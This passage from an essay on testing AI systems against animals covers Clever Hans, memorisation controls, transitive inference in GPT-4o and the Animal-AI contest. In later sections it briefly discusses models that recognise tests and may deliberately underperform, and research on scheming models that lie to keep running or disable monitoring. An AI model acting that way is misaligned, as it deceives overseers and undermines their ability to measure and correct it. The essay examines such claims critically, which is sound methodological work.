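6. Describe what each side had experienced before the test, including the animals' rearing and training and whatever is known about the model's training data.
7. Give separate numbers for models, task versions, prompts and runs, and for individual animals and their trials.
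8. Put the interface into the claim, for example "this model, with a text map and 500 characters of notes, scored higher than these rats in this maze".

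## Ruling out simpler explanations of success and failure

"This model scored higher than these rats in this maze" is a claim only about scores. To make a claim about an ability, a tester has to show that neither the model nor the rats got their scores by an easier method. The best-known case is still Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do sums.

### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

Hans was a horse who answered questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 people credited his success to everything from real understanding to magnetism and thought waves, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the explanations. *Clever Hans* describes how Pfungst showed the horse cards with numbers for him to tap. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain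 the difference.

To test addition, Pfungst and Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the same sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

Hans evidently needed somebody who knew the answer. To test whether he also needed to see that person, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 problems right when the questioner was in view, and 6% of 35 when the questioner was not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort did not cause the difference.

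An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much less clear. Hans got 24% of 25 problems right when he certainly could not see the questioner. In another 39 he might have peeked over the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as unseen, as von Osten did, would have found him right about 53% of the time and concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

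Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and when Hans reached the right number they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head. Hans started tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst tested this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20. The cue also explained Hans's small errors, since a late jerk produced one tap too many. Sometimes the signal came in the middle of a tap and Hans drew his hoof back, which made it look as though he had noticed a mistake.

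The test with blinders left open the possibility that the horse could count but refused to perform without a familiar person in view. Pfungst ruled this out by controlling the horse at will. When he asked for 13, he got it to tap 20, which a horse that could count would not have done.

### Matching by memorising

Farrer (1967) trained three chimpanzees to look at a sample picture and then choose the same picture from four. They scored over 90%. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) explains that Farrer used only 24 displays, and the correct choice in each never changed. The chimpanzees had memorised the answers instead of matching the pictures, since they still chose correctly when Farrer left out the sample.

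Bruner and colleagues saw the same thing in rhesus monkeys that had to match coloured patterns to avoid an electric shock. With 40 fixed problems, 11 of 21 monkeys memorised the answers and the other ten matched the patterns. With ten problems, all five monkeys memorised. One monkey learned 200 problems with four choices each, and got 98% right when no sample was shown. Memorisers and matchers needed similar numbers of trials to become accurate, so neither their scores nor their learning speed could be used to tell them apart.

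The remedy was to show each pair of patterns in all four possible arrangements, so that each pattern was correct equally often and appeared equally often on each side. Without the sample, the display gave no clue to the answer. None of the 13 monkeys trained this way from the start, with problems in random order, showed signs of memorising.

The pigeon that matches red and green discs could succeed in an even simpler way. Two colours and two sides give only four displays, and *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that a bird could learn which side to peck for each. It would then be using the sample only as part of a familiar picture, without any idea of sameness.

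Testers can check for this by switching to new pictures. However, *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to fear novelty, so their accuracy drops at first whether or not they have learned the rule. A drop on the first few trials therefore doesn't show that they failed to learn it, but above-chance choices on those trials are good evidence that they did.

### Several controls for one ability

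Experimenters often need a series of controls, because removing one easy way to succeed at a task can create another. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) want researchers who test language models to learn from how psychologists deal with this problem in animals. One of their examples is an experiment by Brannon and Terrace (2000) on whether macaques represent number. If four dots cover more of the screen than two, a monkey can choose by the area covered. Brannon and Terrace therefore kept the total area equal, but this made the dots in the larger group smaller, so the monkey could choose by dot size. They then varied the dot sizes so that size no longer indicated number. They eventually used seven sets of stimuli, each of which addressed a possible way of succeeding without representing number.

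The series can run for years when different laboratories take part. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants mostly reached for the helper. But the climber also bounced at the top after being helped. When Scarf and colleagues (2012) made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, the infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. When the climber bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet half of the time.

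Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that small changes in the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference. Mitchell complains that AI researchers seldom test each other's conclusions this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), in August 2026 Mitchell still considered methods for measuring machine cognition inadequate.

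### Transitive inference and reward history

Someone who knows that Mary is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Kate can work out that Mary is taller than Kate. This is transitive inference, and experimenters have looked for it in animals from monkeys to wasps. Experimenters cannot tell an animal the premises, so they train it on overlapping pairs. With five pictures, labelled A to E here, the pairs are AB, BC, CD and DE, and the animal gets a reward for choosing the picture with the earlier letter.

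Five of the six new pairs contain A or E. These are poor tests because choosing A always earned a reward in training and choosing E never did. The sixth pair is B and D. Each was correct in one training pair and wrong in another, so an animal that prefers B seems to have combined two things it learned, B over C and C over D.

An animal can still appear to make this inference by relying on reward history. Suppose it has had 100 trials with each pair, and made five errors on each of the easy pairs at the ends and 20 on each of the middle pairs. It has then chosen B 85 times and been rewarded 80 times (94%), and chosen D 115 times and been rewarded 95 times (83%). If it picks whichever picture has the higher success rate, it will choose B. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* explains that this can happen because the animal seldom mistakenly chooses B over A,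 which is always correct.

An experimenter can separate the explanations by giving extra training on D over E. If the animal in the example does 500 more of these trials and makes five errors, D's success rate rises to 97%. An animal that chooses by success rate should now pick D over B, while one that has learned the order should still pick B. The mouse study cites an experiment of this kind in which animals kept choosing B.

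*Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* reports a similar test with seven items, A to G. Before the ordinary training, monkeys and people had many trials with F and G, in which F was correct. If reward history guided their choices, they should later have favoured F over D or E, but neither the monkeys nor the people did.

These controls are evidence against simple reward history as the explanation for those subjects' choices, but other animals may rely on it. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training on an olfactory transitive inference task* reports that bees do. Individuals of the same species can also differ. Research summarised by Drake University found that damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that had not been relying on reward values. A ranking based on scores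 alone would treat a bee and a monkey as equals if both preferred B, even if they chose it in different ways.

Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, raises a further problem for comparisons with people. Animals usually get many rewarded trials with a single set of items. In one human version, people see a few two-block towers, work out where two other blocks would go in a taller tower, and then start again with new towers. Phillips suggests testing whether an animal can also succeed the first time it sees a new series. Until someone runs that test, what we call transitive inference in monkeys and in people may be two different abilities.

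### What a simple network can do

There is also a way to pass the test that is neither a tally of rewards nor a chain of reasoning. Suppose a system gives each item a rank, *r*, and chooses the item with the higher rank. Training makes *r*(B) − *r*(C) and *r*(C) − *r*(D) positive. The difference between B and D is their sum:

*r*(B) − *r*(D) = [*r*(B) − *r*(C)] + [*r*(C) − *r*(D)]

It must therefore be positive too, so the system gets the new pair right without a separate step of inference. Cheng and Lippl (2026) show in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that a simple model of neural-network learning does this. The model learns ranks from neighbouring pairs and applies them to new pairs. Extra training on D over E need not raise D's rank above B's, because the ranks must still fit the other pairs.

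A loop can test whether a subject stores only a rank for each item. In rock-paper-scissors, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three rank differences around the loop always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. People and animals can learn such loops, so they must be able to store something besides ranks. Cheng and Lippl's model can learn an exception to a ranking by storing particular pairs as well as ranks. At the extreme where it uses only stored pairs, it can learn anything in training but cannot generalise.

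Ranks are a simpler explanation to rule out if the claim is that a subject reasons step by step from premises, and choosing correctly between B and D is not enough to support that claim. A system that uses ranks does meet the claim that a subject can place items in order and use that order for new pairs.

### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues ran their own case study on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They organised it around five principles:

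1. Design control conditions as an opponent of your own explanation would.
2. Vary the stimuli to see whether success depends on particular ones.
3. Study the kinds of failure, not just how many there are.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Adapt the test to the subject, and note the subject's general limitations.

Their example for the fourth principle is meerkats, which give injured prey to pups too young to hunt. Biologists can call this "functional teaching" without deciding whether a meerkat knows anything about what its pup knows.

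In the first experiment, the prompt listed six neighbouring pairs from a series of seven items, followed by questions about every possible pair. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse of that order, or random eight-character strings. The prompt used either "bigger than" or ">". The second experiment used no such words or symbols. GPT-4o chose between two neutral words, was told whether it was correct, and went on to the next pair, much as an animal would. After ten trials with each of six pairs, it was tested on new pairs of familiar words, such as B and F.

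| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Short questions about A and C, or B and D | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Choices with feedback, new pairs | 40%, roughly chance |

Reversing the order of the animals helps show whether a model is using the premises in the prompt or recalling facts. A model that relied only on the prompt would do equally well on all three lists. A model that relied only on its knowledge of animals would get nearly everything wrong on the reversed list. GPT-4o's results fell between these two patterns, so its knowledge seems to have interfered with an inference it could often make.

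The results on random strings are better evidence of ability than the falling scores suggest. Seven items make 21 pairs, six of which the prompt had already stated. Even if GPT-4o got all six right, an average of 92% over the 21 means it got about 89% of the other 15 right, and it could not have known those answers from training.

The AI system did better on the stated pairs near the beginning and at the very end of the list than on those in the middle, as people and animals do. It was also more accurate when the two items were further apart, a distance effect seen in people, pigeons and macaques. This effect counts against a theory of step-by-step reasoning, because distant pairs need more steps. However, part of it may be due to the ends of the list, since pairs that are further apart are more likely to include an end item. With seven items, two of the five pairs that are two places apart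 include one, while all the pairs five or six places apart do. Comparing distances only among the inner items would remove this confound.

GPT-4o learned the pairs in the feedback task within three to five trials each, then did no better than chance on new ones. Rane and colleagues conclude that it had no transitive inference that generalised. It failed to apply one here, but the pairs it had learned didn't strictly imply the answers to the new ones. One word can be correct against a second, and the second against a third, without the first being correct against the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Monkeys behave as though there were an order, and GPT-4o may not have assumed one. One control would be to tell it that the words have a hidden order. If its score then rose, the original failure would have been in recognising that the words were ordered.

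The result also concerns only one model, GPT-4o, which is now old. Cheng and Lippl found in 2026 that language models with additional training on ordered pairs did extend the order to new pairs, and made the kinds of mistake the theory predicts when the order has exceptions. The two results don't contradict each other, because that training adjusted the models' weights, whereas GPT-4o received only feedback in a conversation.

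### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can sometimes ask a model how it got its answer, which they can't do with a macaque. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is about one basic idea, such as inside and outside, or horizontal and vertical.

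The group tested people and three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people did so about 90% of the time. The models' other rules either did not fit the examples or fitted them but missed the puzzle's intended idea.

In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the models' text version of the grids, such as 8 for light blue. People saw only the colours. Using these numbers is like a monkey using the size of the dots instead of how many there are, except that the testers gave the extra cue only to the models.

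Such a difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model produces 80% of the grids correctly and people produce 70%. If 70% of the model's successes and 90% of people's come with the intended rule, the model has solved 56% of the puzzles as intended and people have solved 63%.

A model may invent its stated rule after producing its answer. Mitchell replies that each model's rule almost always described the grid it had produced, even when the grid was wrong. That makes the rules useful evidence, though the model could still have made the grid by another process that the rule also describes. An unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one either, since several rules may fit a puzzle with three examples. A better test of whether the model has the idea is a new puzzle in which the intended rule and the model's rule lead to different grids.

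Accuracy could also understate how often the models found the intended rule. When they received the puzzles as images, they usually did badly, but they sometimes stated the rule correctly and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged something like the size of the grid.

### When a model has seen the test or recognises one

Bruner's monkeys had to learn their answers during the experiment, but a language model may have learned them beforehand because its training data can include the test itself. Even without the exact item, the model can infer an answer from similar questions. This problem is especially likely with classic animal experiments because journals and textbooks have described them for decades. A model that chooses the correct arm of a maze may be reproducing a standard result.

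*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses invented names in a task based on transitive inference, so that the model has no facts about them to recall. The structure of the problem may still be familiar, however. Changing which response is correct is a stronger control, because a memorised answer then becomes wrong. A model's errors can also show the effects of familiarity. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was unlikely text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent.

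*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features of the questions predict the answers to some benchmarks for language models, so a model could choose correctly without having memorised the answers. A tester can check for this as Farrer did, by leaving out the part of the question that a subject should need. If the model still chooses correctly, the score does not measure what the tester intended.

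A model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing any of the answers, so test recognition is a separate confound. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

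A model that recognises a test might try harder, look for a trick, or behave more cautiously than usual. This matters most when the tester wants to know what the model normally does. For a claim about maximum ability, extra effort is harmless if both the model and the animal make it, but deliberate underperformance is not. To measure the effect, a tester can give the same problem with and without signs of a test, such as a round number of points for success, and see whether the behaviour changes. Showing that a model can recognise tests is not enough to show that recognition changed its behaviour, just as finding that Hans could see von Osten was not enough to show what he was responding to.

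### Morgan's canon and its critics

Psychologists often justify their suspicion of impressive behaviour by appealing to Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting animals with higher mental faculties when lower ones could explain the behaviour. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan formulated it in the 1890s, and later added that it does not apply when independent evidence shows that the animal has the higher faculty.

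The canon has been useful as a reason to run another control, but it is a much weaker way to choose between explanations, because simplicity is not evidence. If memorising and matching both predict a score of 95%, the score does not help us choose between them. Under the canon, we would conclude that the animal memorised, although we know only that it might have.

It can also be hard to say which explanation is simpler. The monkey that learned 200 displays had to store 200 answers, whereas a monkey that matches needs only one rule. Memorising still looks simpler if we count kinds of mental process instead of things learned. Morgan's own standard was a scale from lower to higher faculties, which assumes an order that would first have to be justified.

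Associative learning may also be more powerful than researchers assume when they dismiss behaviour as "merely" associative. In earlier studies, apes and ravens chose tools that they could only use later, and many researchers took this as evidence of planning. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated two of these studies with a learning model in which anything that regularly leads to food becomes valuable itself. The tool gains value this way, so the model picks it up long before it can use it to get food. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in the animals' choices.

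Lind concluded that associative learning could not be ruled out as a complete explanation of those studies. A stronger conclusion would not be justified, because a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without working as the animal does. But the simulations also make it less damaging to call behaviour "only associative". If associative learning lets an animal choose well for the future in a wide range of situations, a critic who denies that this is "real" planning has to say what further behaviour real planning would produce, and then test for it.

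Cameron Buckner calls the tendency to inflate human competence "anthropofabulation". This bias may lead a critic to say that a model or a crow does not really infer because it relies on familiar patterns, while assuming that people reason from explicit principles. But people also take shortcuts. Phillips notes that adults fall back on the slower, trained form of transitive inference when they are unaware that the items have an order. In the ConceptARC study, about one in ten correct human answers came without the intended rule. A fair comparison would give people the same controls as animals and models, and report how many people fail them.

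### Scheming and the apes that learned signs

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) apply these lessons in *Lessons from a Chimp* to the more contentious claim that AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. They compare research into this claim with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

Those attempts produced striking stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have been naming the swan or responding separately to the water and the bird, and we can't tell which from a single anecdote. Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first thought that Nim was making sentences. After studying the video recordings, Terrace concluded that many of Nim's signs were prompted by his teachers or copied from them.

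Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly attributes human traits to its subjects too readily, relies heavily on anecdotes, and lacks a clear theory of what scheming would be. When a transcript shows a model lying to keep itself running, the model might be following a strong hint in its instructions or continuing a familiar kind of story. A control would remove the hint, or change the situation so that lying no longer served the supposed goal. If the model lied just as often after the second change, the goal would be a poor explanation.

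A defender of the scheming research could argue that safety does not depend on settling the mechanism, because a model that disables a monitoring system does the same damage whether it had a secret plan or was imitating a story. One well-documented case can also show that something is possible, whereas a claim about language needs evidence of a general ability. This reply works well for claims about what a model did under stated conditions, some of which could reasonably be called "functional deception". It is less convincing for predictions about what the model will do next, which still require the controls. A model that lies because of a hint should stop when the hint is removed, while a model with a hidden goal might lie whenever that served the goal.

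### What remains after the easy explanation wins

Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a monkey can match pictures, and the monkey's score of 90% raises them to 10 to 1. If the tester then discovers that the monkey could have scored just as well by memorising fixed answers, the odds return to even. They do not fall below even, because the tester still has no evidence that the monkey lacks the ability.

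When Bruner and colleagues replaced the fixed problems with 60 problems shown in every arrangement, the monkeys that had been memorising readily switched to true matching. They became as accurate as the monkeys that had matched from the start, and their training took no longer overall. Although they had earlier chosen correctly without a sample, it would have been wrong to conclude that any of them were incapable of matching.

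To show that a subject lacks an ability, a tester has to remove the easier way to pass and then find that the subject still fails under conditions where it would be expected to succeed if it had the ability. The evidence from Hans comes fairly close to meeting this standard. He failed at reading, counting and adding whenever the cue was missing, although he was used to the questions and wanted the carrots. But his training had rewarded him for watching people, so his failures are better evidence of what he had learned than of what a horse could learn. Similarly, if a language model turns out to have remembered a maze from its training data, its score no longer supports ranking it above a rat, but that is not a reason to rank it below one.

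## Putting AI systems through tests built from animal experiments

The Animal-AI Olympics, a contest held in 2019, used 900 tests, most of them modelled on animal experiments. The organisers kept the tests secret, so developers couldn't train their AI systems on them. GoodAI, one of the partners, wrote in its announcement *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) that the organisers wanted to benchmark AI agents against several animal species.

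### The arena and the secret tests

Each test takes place in a simulated, fenced square arena. The agent is a plain sphere one-fortieth as wide as the arena. As Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment*, the agent can move forwards or backwards, turn, climb ramps and push boxes, but it can't jump or hold anything. It sees through a single camera. They kept the body simple because a complicated one would have introduced confounds.

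Coloured spheres serve as food. A yellow sphere adds points, a green one adds points and ends the test, and a red one subtracts points and ends it. The agent loses points on orange floor and fails on red floor. It also loses points steadily over time, adding up to one point if it uses all its time, which is meant to mimic hunger. The agent passes if its final score is above a set threshold, and for most tests this means collecting as much food as possible before time runs out.

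There are 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each. A later paper on the same software, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, sorts them into ten levels of 30 tasks:

1. Food retrieval: food in an open arena.
2. Preferences: a choice between rewards, for example in a Y-shaped maze.
3. Static obstacles: food behind walls or ramps.
4. Avoidance: food close to dangerous areas.
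5. Spatial reasoning and support: food that is out of sight or up on a ledge.
6. Generalisation: earlier tasks with new colours or shapes.
7. Internal modelling: earlier tasks in which the lights go out.
8. Object permanence and working memory: food that disappears behind something.
9. Numerosity and advanced preferences: a choice between different amounts of food.
10. Causal reasoning: food that the agent can reach only by using an object as a tool.

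Entrants received the arena and all the objects, and could build any training tasks they liked. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) explain that they kept the tests secret because developers usually train an AI system on many rounds of the task they will test it on, which lets it find shortcuts. In animal experiments, they note, researchers often record only an animal's first experience of a new apparatus. Keeping the tests secret prevents an agent from memorising the answers, but the agent can still pass through a simple habit, such as always heading for anything green.

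### A detour task, from laboratory to simulation

One of the simulated tasks in Animal-AI copies a test from the study of self-control in 36 species, in which an animal had to go round to an open end of a transparent cylinder to get food. In the Animal-AI version, a food sphere lies either behind a barrier or inside a transparent cylinder with openings at the sides. The agent has to move away from food it can see to get it.

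The simulation keeps the layout and the conflict between the direct route and the one that works, but it changes the scoring. An animal fails a trial if its first attempt is at the closed side, but an agent could bump into the cylinder three times, go round to an opening and still pass. A slow, careful agent could choose the right route immediately and still run out of time. The simulation also leaves out touch, so the agent can detect an obstacle only from the picture and its own speed.

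These differences make an agent's failures harder to interpret. The two best agents in the contest drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. They may have had poor self-control, or they may not have seen the barrier. To help tell which, a tester could replace it with an opaque wall low enough to leave the food in view. If an agent then went round, it probably hadn't seen the transparent barrier. If it kept pushing, poor self-control would be a better explanation.

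Some laboratory procedures need a workaround in simulation. With a live animal, an experimenter can end a trial as soon as the animal has chosen one side. No experimenter can intervene in the simulated arena, so the designers start the agent on a raised blue platform. Once it moves off on one side, it can't climb back to try the other.

### The contest results

Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months, and most used reinforcement learning. Crosby and colleagues report the results in 12 categories instead of the ten levels. They also tested a short hand-coded program that adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger. The means below cover only the entrants that beat this program overall.

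| Kind of task | Hand-coded program | Mean of better entrants | Best entrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Radial mazes | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Working out where unseen food must be | 0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
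| Object permanence | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Numerosity | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| New colours and surprises | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Lights going out | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

The support and gravity tests include food that falls or rolls down a slope, and the agent is supposed to predict where it will end up. The best score was 12 out of 27, but the hand-coded program, which doesn't model gravity, got 11, so a score of 12 is very weak evidence that an agent understands falling objects.

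The low scores are no more informative. The better entrants scored lower on average than the program. The organisers watched the agents and found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. These agents may have failed the gravity tests simply because they didn't recognise the food.

Object permanence is a better test in this respect, because an agent can't pass by steering towards visible food. The program passed none of the 90 tests, and the best entrant passed 23. But an agent that wanders after the food disappears will sometimes find it by chance, so the 23 passes may not all have come from remembering where it went.

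### Children on the same tests

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) reports how 59 children aged six to ten, playing online at home, did on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The researchers left out seven children who had passed too few of the easiest tasks and compared the other 52 with 30 agents from the contest. On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on each of the other eight. The contest's winner, Trrrrr, and its runner-up, ironbar, both scored at about the 22nd percentile of the children.

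The children and the agents were tested under different conditions. The children watched a two-minute video and played practice rounds. They also had twice as much time, because adults in a pilot study couldn't finish several tasks within the agents' limit. The agents had trained in the arena beforehand, Trrrrr for 70 million steps. The agents also received their own speed as exact numbers, while the children had to judge theirs from what they saw on the screen. This difference may be why the two best agents beat the average child on some of the tests in which the lights go out.

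Nobody supervised the children, so parents may have helped some of them. But the scores may also understate what the children could do. Experience with joystick games was associated with their performance, while age made no significant difference, though there were only seven six-year-olds. The tests probably measured skill at video games in part, and any child without it started at a disadvantage. I think the children's lead over these agents is real, but its size means little.

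The agents' inconsistency is more revealing than their average score. They did much worse at fetching food from an open arena when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Trrrrr got round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent was inside and the food was outside. Of the two tests of delayed gratification, Ironbar passed only the one in which the lights stayed on, and Trrrrr passed only the one in which they went out. If the contest had included only one of these tests, which agent appeared patient would have depended on which test it was.

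Trrrrr's developer had given it a small reward during training for gaining height so that it would seek out ramps, which is useful when the food is beyond one. In one of the hidden-food tests, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for food that had dropped out of sight.

### Three language models from 2024

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. All three models are several generations old, so their results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

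The models played by writing short scripts. "Go" moved the agent a given number of steps, "Turn" rotated it a given number of degrees, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and make a plan. After each script, the model received one picture of the arena and the agent's remaining health. The prompt explained what the objects did and gave advice on how to search.

The models passed some tests on levels 1 and 2 and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. They never did better than the ten best contest entrants as a group, and they did worse than the children on every level. Each model made only 12 attempts per level, so a single pass changes its score by about eight percentage points. The three attempts at each task weren't very independent, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output vary least. For most purposes, each level had closer to four observations than 12.

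Several features of the interface could have lowered the scores, and Mecattaf and colleagues discuss most of them:

- **One picture per script.** A model that turned 180 degrees saw only the final view, and could swing straight past food at 90 degrees without knowing it.
- **Coarse movement.** The models often almost lined up with the food, missed it narrowly and had to come back. Children and contest agents could correct their course at every time step.
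- **A limit of 30 scripts.** The researchers set this to save money, and it hurt most when there was a lot of food to collect or the route needed many small adjustments.
- **No learning across tasks.** Every task began afresh, whereas the children could get used to the game over all 40.

The prompt probably made the second problem worse by telling the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. A model that is 20 units from food and 10 degrees off course will pass about 3.5 units from the food's centre (20 × sin 10°), which is three and a half times the agent's width. To correct this while following the advice, it has to turn too far one way and then partly back.

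Showing the models a worked example, with pictures of the objects, made no consistent difference on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Claude got worse on level 1 and better on level 2, and Gemini either stayed the same or got worse. With so few attempts, these changes may well be noise. The example also doesn't address the steering problem, since a model can work out what the game requires and still drive past the food.

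A model that fails to reach food in plain sight will also fail to reach food that it has correctly worked out is behind a wall. The low scores on the later levels therefore don't show that these models lacked object permanence or an understanding of tools. A tester could use the "Think" commands to score whether the written plan named the right hiding place, separately from whether the agent got there. A model that often planned correctly but didn't reach the food would mainly need better controls for moving the agent.

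### Later agents and current models

The 900 tests became public after the contest, so later developers could train on them. Voudouris and colleagues trained two agents for 25 million steps on one version of each of the 300 tasks, then tested them on all three versions. The agents were Dreamer-v3, which learns to predict the results of its actions, and one that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

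Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the contest, even though it had practised a third of the tests and close variants of the rest. A hand-coded program that could sense the distance to objects would have come 27th. The PPO agent would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. The winner, Trrrrr, had also used PPO, but with a different network and a training course designed by hand, so an agent's score should not be treated as a measure of the method behind it.

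The training course also mattered in a simulated operant chamber, where an agent had to press a button and then fetch the food that appeared. Dreamer-v3 learned this from the full task alone, but did significantly better when training started it right in front of the button and gradually increased the distance, much as trainers shape a rat's behaviour. The PPO agent did not learn to press the button from the full task alone. With gradual training it solved some versions, but its scores were still not significantly better than those of an agent moving at random.

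In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz give the agent limbs so that it moves more like an animal. They also randomise the tests, which makes them harder to memorise now that the originals are public. But an agent that can't yet walk well will fail tests of memory and reasoning for that reason alone.

There seem to be no published Animal-AI results for language models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is from Spinelli's *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 steered a real mobile robot without being trained to. The model briefly kept track of objects that had left the camera's view. It also drove into an object, then reversed to look at what had happened. The study was exploratory and had no animals or children for comparison, and we can't infer from it how GPT-5.1 would score on the 40 tasks. But it is another reason not to assume that language models still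 fail as they did in 2024.

### The missing animals

Chicks only a few days old can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, while the best contest entrant passed about a quarter of the object permanence tests. But no chick has taken those tests, and as far as published work shows, neither has any other live animal, so we can't conclude that the best agents of 2019 were below a chick.

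In 2020, Crosby and colleagues wrote that they were running experiments to compare animals, agents and people directly. The comparison that followed in 2022 was between AI agents and children. In a 2025 update of their paper, Voudouris and colleagues say they designed the controls to be easy for primates as well as people, but the studies they list all involve people or AI. Animal-AI therefore ranks AI systems against children and other AI systems, and its only link to animals is that its tasks resemble those given to animals.

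The resemblance between a simulated task and the animal experiment it is based on can be misleading. Two of the 40 tasks are based on experiments in which an animal pulls a string or hook to bring food within reach. In a 1978 study by Redshaw, human infants could do this with real objects at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants at about 26 weeks. The children in the Animal-AI study were between six and ten years old, and on average they did badly on both simulated versions. If the simulated and real tasks were interchangeable, these results would rank the average child in the study below an infant gorilla.

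The simulation introduced contextual variables that, the researchers suggest, could help explain the children's trouble. The simulated hook is so large that the player can't see the whole scene at once, and the player can't pull it. Instead, the player has to turn away from the food and push the hook, or reverse into it, and so doesn't get the encouragement of seeing the food come steadily closer.

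Other researchers had already validated the tests on people and animals, which Mecattaf and colleagues count as a strength. But that work used real strings, cylinders and screens, and the hook tasks show that a simulated copy needs its own validation. Bugaud's related complaint is that Animal-AI doesn't closely follow the procedures of particular rodent experiments.

### The designers' case

Animal-AI's designers make better arguments for using it to study animals, which doesn't require ranking AI systems against them. Researchers still disagree about how animals keep track of hidden objects. With Animal-AI, they can build agents that do it in different ways, see what mistakes each one makes, and look for the same mistakes in real animals. They can then use what they find to design the next agent. They can also retrain an agent on different experience, whereas raising another group of chimpanzees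 takes years.

The study of children also made the tests fairer to AI. Until then, the organisers had only assumed that people could solve the simulated tasks. At least six children passed each of the 40 tasks, so none is impossible, though some are clearly very hard.

This is a good case for Animal-AI as a laboratory, but a much weaker one for the 2019 announcement's aim of benchmarking AI against animal species, because that would require the animals to take the tests.

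### Putting animals and AI in the same apparatus

Researchers already test some animals in simulated worlds. Voudouris and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees navigated a virtual environment to find hidden fruit (Allritz and colleagues, 2022), and other work that used virtual environments to study short-term memory in capuchin monkeys. The chimpanzee researchers did not test AI in their environment. The children's study proposes testing animals in Animal-AI itself, using a joystick, a touchscreen, virtual reality or a full-size copy of the arena.

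AI agents can already use the same experimental apparatus as people. In *CogArena* (2026), they take psychology experiments through a web browser, as human volunteers do, instead of reading a description of them. The benchmark examines whether an agent can complete the task and whether its data show the patterns that people reliably produce. Four models had ten sessions on each task.

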